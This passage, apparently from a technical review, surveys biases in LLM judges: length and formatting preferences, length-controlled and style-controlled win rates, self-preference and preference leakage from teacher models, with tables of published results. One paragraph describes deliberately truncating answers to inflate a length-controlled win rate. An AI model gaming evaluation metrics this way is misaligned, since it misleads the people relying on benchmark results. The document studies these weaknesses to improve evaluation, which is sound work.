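$$P_x = \sigma\big(a + \phi\tanh(z_x) + \psi\,\gamma_x\big)$$

The model term $a$ measures how much the judge favours the model overall. The variable $z_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the opponent's, divided by the standard deviation of that difference over all prompts. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly relative length predicts the verdict. The $\tanh$ function levels off at −1 and 1, so each further increase in length matters less. The last term accounts for prompts that are unusually easy or hard for the opponent. Its difficulty score $\gamma_x$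 comes from a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard. But $a$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are fitted separately for each model, so adding a model does not change the existing scores.

To get the length-controlled win rate, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages over the $n$ prompts:

$$\text{controlled win rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \sigma\big(a + \psi\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose a model has $a = 0.2$ and $\phi = 0.8$, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than its opponent's. Ignoring the prompt term, length adds $0.8\tanh(1) \approx 0.61$ to the log-odds. The raw win rate is $\sigma(0.81)$, or 69%, and the controlled rate is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%. The model still wins, but its margin over 50% falls from 19 points to 5. If its answers were one standard deviation shorter, its raw rate would be 40% and its controlled rate would still be 55%, so the correction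 can turn an apparent loss into a win.

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table gives each model's lowest and highest win rates across these two instructions and the standard prompt, and the gap in points.

| Model | Raw win rate | Raw gap | Controlled win rate | Controlled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% to 51.6% | 9.7 |
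| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% to 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% to 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% to 23.7% | 0.7 |

The control removed nearly all the variation for Mixtral and most of it for GPT-4 Turbo. For the other two models, the gap narrowed only a little in points, although it became much smaller relative to their higher scores. Some remaining variation is reasonable, since a model told to be brief may leave out useful content. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a similar range, 23% to 29%, for one model when only its instructed length changed.

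When AlpacaEval win rates were adjusted for answer length, RLHF models lost the most. Snorkel's DPO-tuned Mistral model fell eight places on the leaderboard as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline model's, rose twenty places. The leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but this increase was measured on 38 models and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

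### How much of a DPO gain remains

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, report raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 results before and after DPO. They started from two instruction-tuned models and used one of three reward models (GRM, FsfairX or INF) to choose the best and worst of five answers to each training prompt. The gains below are their results after DPO minus their results before it, in percentage points.

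| Base model | Labels from | Change in length | Raw gain | Controlled gain | Share of gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GRM | +11% | 15.4 | 11.4 | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | FsfairX | +20% | 17.7 | 11.7 | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | INF | +12% | 17.6 | 14.5 | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GRM | +18% | 17.1 | 10.4 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | FsfairX | +28% | 18.4 | 7.0 | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | INF | +27% | 21.3 | 10.6 | 50% |

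After the correction, all six tuned models still beat their base models on the benchmark, but by smaller margins. The correction also changed the ranking. For Gemma, FsfairX labels gave a higher raw win rate than GRM labels, but a lower corrected one.

In the fifth row, most of the correction applies to the base model. The base Gemma model's answers were much shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, and controlling for length raised its win rate from 40.2% to 48.4%. The tuned model's rate fell only from 58.6% to 55.3%. A length-controlled gain therefore depends on how long both models' answers are compared with those of the model they are judged against, as well as with each other.

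For one version of the training data, Shinoda and colleagues estimated how much of each FsfairX score was due to length and subtracted that amount before choosing the pairs. After tuning on this data, Gemma's answers on AlpacaEval were only 1% longer than before, but its raw win rate still rose from 40.2% to 51.3%. On the MT-Bench questions, its answers had fewer paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers than the base model's. These results are better evidence of a gain in content than a controlled win rate alone, because they do not rely on a regression to estimate how answers of equal length would have fared. They also suggest that much of the original 18.4-point gain could be achieved without longer answers, although the two tuned models learned from different pairs and may have learned different things.

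Raw scores alone can be hard to interpret. *BA-DPO* (2026) compared several tuning methods on MultiPref, a human-labeled dataset, and found that the judge ranked the 8-billion-parameter models in exact order of answer length. Many researchers now treat the controlled win rate as the main result, as *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) does, while also reporting the raw win rate and average length.

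### Bold text, lists and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate formatting from length and content by making pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature, with 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge would prefer the version with the feature about half the time.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
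|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |

FsfairX also supplied some of the labels in the Gemma and Llama experiments above, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. Both strongly favour bold text, so a model that learns from FsfairX to use more of it can also score higher with GPT-4 Turbo. Shinoda and colleagues found that after Gemma was tuned on FsfairX labels, its average number of bold markers per MT-Bench answer rose from 14.8 to 18.6. Its answers also used fewer exclamation marks, consistent with FsfairX's bias against them. The two models' biases do not always match, and a model that learned from FsfairX to avoid emojis would score somewhat lower with GPT-4 Turbo.

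A small amount of biased data can make a reward model prefer bold text or lists. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on about 70,000 pairs that contained neither. It preferred the bold version of an answer 57.5% of the time. This rose to 88.0% when they added pairs favouring bold text that made up 0.7% of the data. The same proportion of pairs favouring lists raised the preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%.

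They then used several of these reward models to label answers for DPO. All the tuned Llama models used more bold text and lists than their base model, even with labels from the reward model whose training data contained neither. PPO and a version of DPO that repeatedly labels the model's latest answers increased the bias further, because both keep rewarding whatever formatting the model has just learned.

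People share some of these preferences. In Chatbot Arena votes, the winning answers were longer on average and more often contained bold text and lists. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger than people's, and that it also favored emojis and links, for which they found no human preference. These comparisons are less conclusive than the ones with identical answers, because the winning answers may also have had better content.

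### How style control works

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, extended the regression approach to the site's human votes. Their Bradley-Terry model has a strength for each language model and coefficients for four style features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. For features $f_A$ and $f_B$ of the two answers, the comparison starts from

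$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

and is then normalised. A difference of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The style-controlled ranking uses only the models' strengths and leaves out the style terms.

The style coefficients are the same for all models, whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found that length had by far the largest effect. When style was controlled, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose substantially.

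Arena-Hard applies the same kind of control to an LLM judge's verdicts. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) reports that this control lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 83.0 to 73.3 and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 75.5 to 83.2, which put Claude in first place. Arena-Hard's judge prompt, reproduced in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), already includes a request for concise answers, so corrections this large suggest that instructions alone do not remove the bias.

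Style control is now common. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party summary of the site, lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view in October 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival arena that controls for length, formatting and loading time. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports scores on the second version of Arena-Hard with and without style control.

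### When a longer answer is also better

The main objection to these controls is that longer answers can contain more useful content. A regression can show that longer answers tend to win, but not whether they win because the judge favors length or because they explain more. Suppose only half of the worked example's length coefficient of 0.8 reflected bias and the rest reflected useful detail. Removing the biased half would give a win rate of 62%, between the raw 69% and the controlled 55%.

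Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an evaluator wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long. They defend it mainly with evidence that the controlled win rate is harder to manipulate and agrees better with human votes. The agreement is informative because the human rankings they used were not controlled for style. If people favoured longer answers as much as the judge did, removing the effect of length should have made the benchmark agree with them less. The better agreement therefore suggests that the judge favoured length more than people did, but not that its effect should be removed completely.

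Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang also concede that length and quality may be related in ways their data do not capture, since working through a reasoning problem step by step, for instance, can make an answer both longer and better. They present style control as a first step and propose randomised trials that would vary length and formatting directly.

Later evidence for the empirical defence is weaker. Liu and colleagues compared benchmark rankings of 23 models with Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking from April 2025. The correlation was 0.761 for AlpacaEval's raw win rate and 0.746 for its length-controlled rate. Arena-Hard's correlation also fell with style control, from 0.905 to 0.882. Differences this small are uncertain with only 23 models. The length-controlled version did better when Liu and colleagues averaged the AlpacaEval rankings with those from IFEval, a separate test of instruction-following.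 But they did not find the large improvement that Dubois and colleagues reported in 2024.

Length and formatting also predicted which answers won human votes in France. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a government-backed arena. After they adjusted for other style features and model identity, a one-standard-deviation increase in relative length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning. The figure for bold text was 11.0%, enough to raise an even chance of winning to about 53%. Adjusting for all the style features together moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks, but comparisons with other benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

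When comparing a tuned model with its base model, it makes sense to report both the raw and the length-controlled win rates. The raw rate measures how often the judge prefers the tuned model's answers as users would receive them. The controlled rate estimates how much of that preference would remain if both models' answers were the same length. Neither rate measures how much of the added length users would find useful.

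### What length control can miss

An adjustment covers only the features that someone has chosen to measure, so controlling for length does not remove biases unrelated to length. *From Lists to Emojis* shows that adding a few asterisks for bold text can change a verdict, even though the wording stays the same and the length barely changes. Arena's developers later extended style control to the emotional tone of answers, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*.

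Reducing one bias during training can also strengthen another. When Shinoda and colleagues tuned Gemma on GRM labels with a length penalty, its MT-Bench answers became about 10% shorter than the base model's but had more bold markers (18.3 versus 14.8) and more exclamation marks. On AlpacaEval, the tuned model's raw win rate was 9.8 points higher than the base model's, even though its answers were shorter there too. Length cannot explain that gain, but formatting might explain part of it.

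A length-controlled win rate can be manipulated. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the length correction attributed the losses to length and raised it to 25.9%. Adding regularisation, which penalises large values of the length coefficient, reduced the figure to 12.2%. A model that happens to write short answers where it performs badly could benefit in the same way, though by less.

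The estimate is also less reliable when one model's answers are almost always longer. On two of their three datasets, Singhal and colleagues found little overlap in length between the base model's answers and the PPO model's. A regression can still estimate a win rate for equally long answers, but it must extrapolate from pairs of very different lengths. Evaluators can check for this by reporting how often the two models' answers were similar in length and which model won those pairs. If too few pairs are similar in length, evaluators can ask both models to write to the same length and judge the new answers.

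## Does the judge favour models trained on its own output or its own preferences?

An LLM judge may also favour answers that resemble its own in ways that length and style controls do not capture, such as typical phrasing or how an explanation is structured. This can happen because the judge wrote one of the answers (self-preference) or because one of the models learned from the judge's answers or verdicts (preference leakage). Leakage is the greater worry in comparisons between a tuned model and its base model, because self-preference tends to affect both similarly, while often only the tuned model has learned from the judge.

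### When a judge prefers its own answers

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's and picks its own 70% of the time. That rate would be right if its answers were better on 70% of the prompts, so researchers need a separate estimate of quality to measure bias.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, obtained one by having GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 compare the same answers. They call the majority verdict the gold judgment. Their DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate those answers get from the gold judgment. In the Bradley-Terry model this is

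$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta_x + b_x) - \sigma(\delta_x)\big]$$

where $\delta_x$ is the log-odds that an unbiased judge would prefer the judge's own answer to prompt $x$, $b_x$ is the extra log-odds from self-preference, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts.

On 500 AlpacaEval prompts, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct overrated its own answers relative to the gold judgment, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own. The gold judgment gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 54.5% against Llama's. Qwen gave its own answers 52.3%, for a DBG score of −2.2 points, and Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, for a DBG score of +4.5. Without the gold judgment, the difference between the two models' verdicts would look like mild self-preference by Qwen.

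The gold judgment also comes from LLMs, so it will reflect any preference the three panel members share. When Chen and colleagues compared it with human choices on 100 prompts, the two agreed on 74% of the answer pairs, but their overall win rates differed by at most 3 points for each of three pairs of models.

A high DBG score can also come from a judge that is bad at judging. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answers a win rate of 49.5% against those of the 70-billion-parameter version, whereas their win rate under the gold judgment was 27.9%. The difference is a DBG score of 21.6 points, but a judge choosing at random would have scored 22.1, so the score need not reflect strong self-preference. Chen and colleagues concluded from results like this one that larger models favour themselves less.

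The result also depends on how ties are counted, meaning verdicts that change when the answers swap order. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked its own answer in both orders on 51.8% of prompts, picked the opponent's in both on 1.8%, and changed its verdict on the rest. Chen and colleagues drop the changed verdicts, which gives Haiku's answers a win rate of 96.6%, above the gold figure of 88.0%. Counting each changed verdict as half a win would give 75.0%, below the gold figure, so the same verdicts could suggest bias either for or against its own answers.

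### How much is only poor judgment?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use a baseline to separate self-preference from a judge's general weakness. They look only at questions on which the judge's own answer lost to a reference answer, according to an answer key or independent LLM judges, so any vote for the judge's own answer is a mistake. They measure how likely the judge is to make that mistake, then replace its answer with another model's answer that also lost to the same reference and measure again. They count only the excess of the first figure over the second as self-preference.

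Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, the excess averaged only 10.4% of the self-preference measured without the baseline, and only 51% of the results remained statistically significant. The 10.4% does not apply to DBG scores, because self-preference measured without the baseline includes every mistaken vote for the judge's own answer, including some that an unbiased judge would also make.

The baseline also reverses the apparent effect of model size. These results are for the Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models on AlpacaEval and use answers and gold judgments from the DBG study.

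| Judge | Probability of choosing its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judges chose the losing answer about half the time, whoever had written it, so they were close to guessing. The 32-billion-parameter judge made far fewer mistakes, but about half of its mistakes in its own favour disappeared when another model had written the losing answer. Some judges showed more self-preference, with an excess of 22.9 points for Gemma 2 9B on AlpacaEval and 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU.

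The method's weakness is that two answers can both lose to a third without being equally bad. On two sets of news summaries, GPT-4's excess was about −18 and −23 points. Either GPT-4 disfavours its own summaries or the replacements were better than the originals. Roytburg and colleagues tried stricter matching, first using only replacements with the same wrong answer and then only replacements from models of similar overall accuracy. The results were consistent but noisier, which is reassuring for questions with a right answer but less so for open-ended ones.

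Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided the problem by comparing answers of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs twice, with the order of the answers swapped. A model's bias is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus the share of pairs without its own answer in which it chose a designated answer both times.

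LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, choosing its own answers 74.1% of the time and the designated ones 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own answers the most, choosing them 19.3% of the time and the designated ones 42.2%. Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them, so a judge does not always overrate its own work.

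This baseline corrects for how often a judge changes its verdict, but not for its general preferences. If a judge prefers long answers and also writes them, it will favour its own for the same reason it favours anyone's long answers. Yang and colleagues would still count that as self-preference. The cause of the preference matters to someone studying whether models recognise their own writing, but the effect on a win rate is the same.

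### Why self-preference largely cancels between a tuned model and its base

In a tuned-against-base comparison, both answers come from one model family. Let $s_T$ and $s_B$ be the extra log-odds that a judge gives the tuned and base answers for resembling its own. Leaving other biases aside, the log-odds of a win for the tuned model are

$$q + s_T - s_B$$

where $q$ is the effect of content. For an unrelated judge, both extra terms should be near zero. A judge from the same family as the two models may have large values for both, but only their difference changes the verdict. What remains is whatever tuning did to the resemblance.

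Chen and colleagues tested the case where the argument is weakest, in which one of the two models is also the judge. They compared five pretrained models with their post-trained versions on AlpacaEval. Post-training here includes supervised fine-tuning as well as any preference tuning, so the quality gaps are larger than preference tuning alone would usually produce. The table gives the post-trained model's win rate according to each judge.

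| Model | Pretrained version judges | Gold judgment | Post-trained version judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 78.1% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.2% | 72.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.3% | 81.5% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.4% | 83.4% | 90.8% |

The five post-trained models did not consistently overrate themselves. On average, the win rates they gave themselves were within a point of the gold judgment, though individual models ranged from 11.2 points below it (Qwen2.5 72B) to 7.4 points above it (Gemma). In both Qwen pairs, each version rated the other more highly than the gold judgment did. All fifteen win rates are above 50%, so the choice of judge never changed which model won.

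These results are evidence against judges systematically inflating the margin, but they show that a judge can still misstate it badly for other reasons. A separate model from the same family should be less biased as a judge than either model being compared, since it wrote neither answer.

AlpacaEval 2 compares each model's answers with the judge's own, so any preference the judge has for its own answers lowers the scores of both the tuned model and the base model. Suppose an unbiased judge would give them 45% and 30%. If self-preference lowered each model's log-odds of winning by 0.5, they would score 33.2% and 20.6%, and the gain would shrink from 15 points to 12.5. Subtracting the base model's score from the tuned model's cancels most of the bias, and the rest makes the gain look smaller than it is.

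### How preference leakage differs

Preference leakage does not cancel in this way if only the tuned model has learned from the judge. A developer might use GPT-4o to choose the better answer in each training pair, tune the base model on those choices, and then use GPT-4o to compare the two models. Only the tuned model has been trained on GPT-4o's choices, so $s_T$ may rise while $s_B$ stays the same.

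The relevant data is what was used to turn the base model into the tuned one. If the base model had already learned from GPT-4o's answers during supervised fine-tuning, the tuned model inherits that resemblance, and much of its effect should cancel when the two are compared. Tuning on human choices afterwards could even reduce the resemblance.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the bias using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on each set of answers produced three students from Mistral 7B and three from Qwen2.5 14B, and the students in each group differed only in their teacher. The study started from the pretrained versions of both models because the instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from other LLMs. The teachers then judged the students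 in each group against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

For two students, let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the win rates that they get from their own teachers, and $o_1$ and $o_2$ the win rates that they get from each other's. The preference leakage score simplifies to

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{r_1 - o_1}{r_1 + o_1} + \frac{r_2 - o_2}{r_2 + o_2}\right)$$

If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, both fractions are 20 / 100 and the score is 20%. In one real comparison on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a 55.1% win rate over Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%, which resulted in a score of 18.4%.

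Both judges saw the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students cannot by itself produce a positive score. When there are no ties and the students are about evenly matched, the score is close to the percentage-point gap between the two judges' win rates, which is 18.3 in this example. If the judges were equally biased, each would have added about 9 points to its own student's win rate, but the score does not measure how the bias is split between them. Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare answers to 100 of the prompts, and concluded that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

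### Where leakage appears

The table gives the scores for each pair of teachers, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score can be near zero even if both judges are biased, because GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences and so favour each other's students as much as their own. Li and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found scores of 10% to 15% when it was paired with GPT-4o or Gemini, but again near zero with Llama.

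The judges apparently do not need to recognise their students to favour them. When the judges were asked whether an answer came from a model trained on their data, they did about as well as chance or worse, but a small text classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up detectable patterns from their teachers, and the judges could reward those patterns without identifying their source. Leakage was weakest on mathematical questions and stronger on writing and programming, where there is more than one good answer.

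Leakage also depends on how the students learn and how closely the judge is related to the teacher. The scores below are all for Mistral students with teachers from the GPT and Gemini families.

| What the students received | Judges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | The teachers themselves | 23.6% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from an earlier student, to new prompts | The original teachers | 22.3% |
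| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | Same series (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | Different series (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |
| DPO on the teacher's choices | The teachers themselves | 5.2% |
| Four of the teacher's answers as examples in the prompt | The teachers themselves | −2.7% |

The second row shows that a preference can pass through an intermediate model, even when the second round of training uses different prompts. This makes leakage hard to rule out from a list of training data, because a dataset written by one model may carry traits of another. Mixing in other data weakens the effect, but there is no clear threshold at which it disappears. Li and colleagues varied the teacher's share of the training data from 10% to 70%, and the score rose as the share increased.

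The drop to 2.8% for judges of a different series is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker models as well as more distant relatives of the teachers. A judge that guesses more often gives both students win rates closer to 50%, which lowers the score even if it favours its related student just as strongly.

### What 5.2% means for a DPO gain

The DPO result is the most relevant to preference tuning. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data, then had GPT-4o and Gemini choose between two sampled answers to each prompt and used each teacher's choices to tune one student. The teachers only labelled answers and wrote none for the students to imitate, which may explain why the score was so much lower than for supervised fine-tuning. Leakage could be larger if the preferred answers also come from the judge, as they do in some preference datasets.

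The 5.2% DPO score is the average of 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval, and it comes from a single pair of students. Rewording the judge prompt moved the near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama's Mistral students by 6.0 points on Arena-Hard and 2.6 on AlpacaEval, so the DPO score is hard to distinguish from no leakage.

If both judges were equally biased, the 5.2%, taken at face value, would mean that each added 2 or 3 points to its own student's win rate. A bias of that size would hardly matter to the 64.5% that Najafi and Fyshe report for their best DPO version of Llama 3, but it could account for a win rate of 52%.

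However, this score compares two tuned students with different teachers, not a tuned model with its base. If GPT-4o and Gemini both favour bullet points, both students learn to use them, and the effect cancels out of the score. That shared preference would still inflate a tuned model's win rate against its base, which was trained on neither set of labels. The score may also overstate the bias, since part of the gap between judges could come from each judge marking down habits taught by the other's labels, which would not affect a comparison with the base model.

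To measure the effect directly, researchers could tune two copies of one base model, one on judge A's labels and the other on judge B's, and have both judges compare each copy with the base. Suppose A gives the copy tuned on its own labels a 62% win rate against the base and the other copy 58%, while B gives its own copy 59% and A's 57%. Both copies beat the base under both judges, but each judge favours the copy tuned on its own labels, A by 4 points and B by 2. Biases that raise both copies' win rates equally would cancel out in these differences but still inflate all four win rates.

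### Judges that learned from another judge

Leakage can also occur when the judge has learned from the model that supplied the tuned model's labels. Many open judges are trained on GPT-4's verdicts because GPT-4 is expensive to run. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Mistral 7B as a judge on verdicts and written explanations from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested it on pairs of answers, one written by GPT-4 with deliberate flaws and a better one written by another model.

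With one training dataset, the judge taught by GPT-4 chose the better answer only 18.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the judge taught by GPT-3.5. With another dataset, the figures were 25.3% and 31.4%. The judge taught by GPT-4 was more accurate on ordinary benchmarks, so the difference isn't explained by it being a weaker judge in general. Both judges probably scored so low largely because the flawed answers were designed to mislead.

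Liu and colleagues repeated the test using only training examples on which both teachers had given the same verdict, so the two judges learned from the same verdicts but different explanations. The gap shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0 with the first dataset but grew from 6.1 to 7.3 with the second. Explanations alone can evidently pass on a preference, but the evidence that verdicts add to it is mixed. This fits the small leakage from DPO, which learns from verdicts without explanations.

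An open judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts is therefore not an independent check on a model tuned with GPT-4's labels, even if different companies developed the two. Liu and colleagues propose adding an assistant model that does not share the teacher's preference. It helps filter out doubtful labels and rewrites the explanations before the judge learns from them.

### Correcting for leakage

Telling the judge to be impartial does not appear to help. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on human-labelled pairs with GPT-4 as the judge. They measured error bias, which is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the related model's answer when people had preferred the other, minus the share on which it made the opposite mistake. A judge that made the first mistake on 30% of the relevant pairs and the second on 12% would have an error bias of 18 points. A judge that made both mistakes equally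 often would score zero, however inaccurate it was.

| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Paraphrasing the text before judging | 18.7 |
| Asking the judge to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Subtracting one overall estimate of the bias | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration adjusts each new verdict for the bias estimated from similar cases in a held-out set. It removed more than half of the error bias, whereas a single adjustment for all cases made the bias slightly worse, perhaps because leakage varies so much between types of question. The main drawback of contextual calibration is that it needs a held-out set that resembles the evaluation prompts.

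Li and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they describe the data in two different ways. According to one description, one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna; according to the other, GPT-4 itself wrote one answer and a student wrote the second. If the latter is correct, the test would measure self-preference at least as much as leakage.

Rewriting the answers into a common style worked better in a separate experiment. Qwen3 8B rewrote the students' answers to neutralise one kind of feature at a time while keeping the content. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when distinctive style was removed, to 9.8% when formatting was removed, and to 11.2% when the wording was changed. For the students of Llama and Gemini, it fell only from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. The weaker effect of changing the wording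 may help explain why ordinary paraphrasing failed in the test above.

Rewriting can also erase real differences between models. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite answers from the pretrained 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models in an "attractive" style, and the smaller model's DBG score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. The smaller model scored its own answers almost the same before and after rewriting (49.5% and 49.8%), but the gold judgment of those answers rose from 30.8% to 42.6%. The DBG score therefore fell because the two sets of answers had become closer in quality, while the judge remained as biased as before. In a comparison of tuned and base models, such rewriting could hide a real improvement in clarity or organisation.

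The more direct remedy is to use a judge with no known connection to the training data. This leaves the answers as users would see them and needs no calibration set. However, the judge's independence is hard to verify because most developers don't disclose their training data. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama also suggest that judges from different companies can share the same preferences. Evaluators can learn more by running both a related and an unrelated judge on the same answers and reporting both win rates. If the related judge gives 64% and the unrelated one 56%, leakage is one possible cause of the gap, as are differences in ability or other biases. If both give about 60%, leakage specific to the related judge is probably small, but a preference common to both could still be inflating the result.

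## Which mitigation methods bring a judge closer to human preferences?

Removing a judge's bias does not necessarily make it agree with people more often. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and an evaluator retrains it until length no longer affects its verdicts. If it has learned nothing else, it now picks at random, and it may agree with people less often because people often prefer the longer answer. Evaluators therefore have to measure whether a mitigation method increases agreement with people as well as whether it reduces the bias.

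### Consistency without agreement

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models judged 300 answers to 100 questions. Each judge scored every answer from 0 to 100 three times, and nine people independently scored the same answers. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.275). Qwen2.5 7B was slightly less consistent (92.3%) and agreed slightly better with people (0.340). The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than with the human scores, so agreement between two judges isn't good evidence that either is right.

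Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. This would not distort a comparison between two models if it affected both equally, but a weak correlation with human scores would.

These figures probably do not apply to stronger judges. The answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and Tiwari tested individual scores rather than direct comparisons. The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which is unusually high and may mean that many answers were plainly bad.

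A judge's overall correlation with human ratings can also make it look better than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts lead to better answers from every model, and a judge that detects this will have a higher overall correlation without being better at choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

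On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which answer was better, instead of having it score each answer separately, reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Agreement with the reference scores rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, counting each of the judge's ties as half an agreement. Among pairs that GPT-5's separate scores had left tied, its direct choice was right 66.3% of the time when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. An evaluator should therefore measure agreement on pairs from the tuned model and its base rather than rely on a figure from easier pairs.

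### Five judges and nine methods

Soumik measured biases and human agreement for the same judges. He tested a simple prompt and eight alternatives on five models, using 400 MT-Bench pairs with human labels. His main results cover four of the alternatives:

- an order swap, with a tie if the two verdicts differ
- a rubric with five criteria
- step-by-step reasoning before the verdict
- a combination of all three.

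The other four were a majority vote over repeated calls to one model, a panel of different models, a reference answer, and a larger combination.

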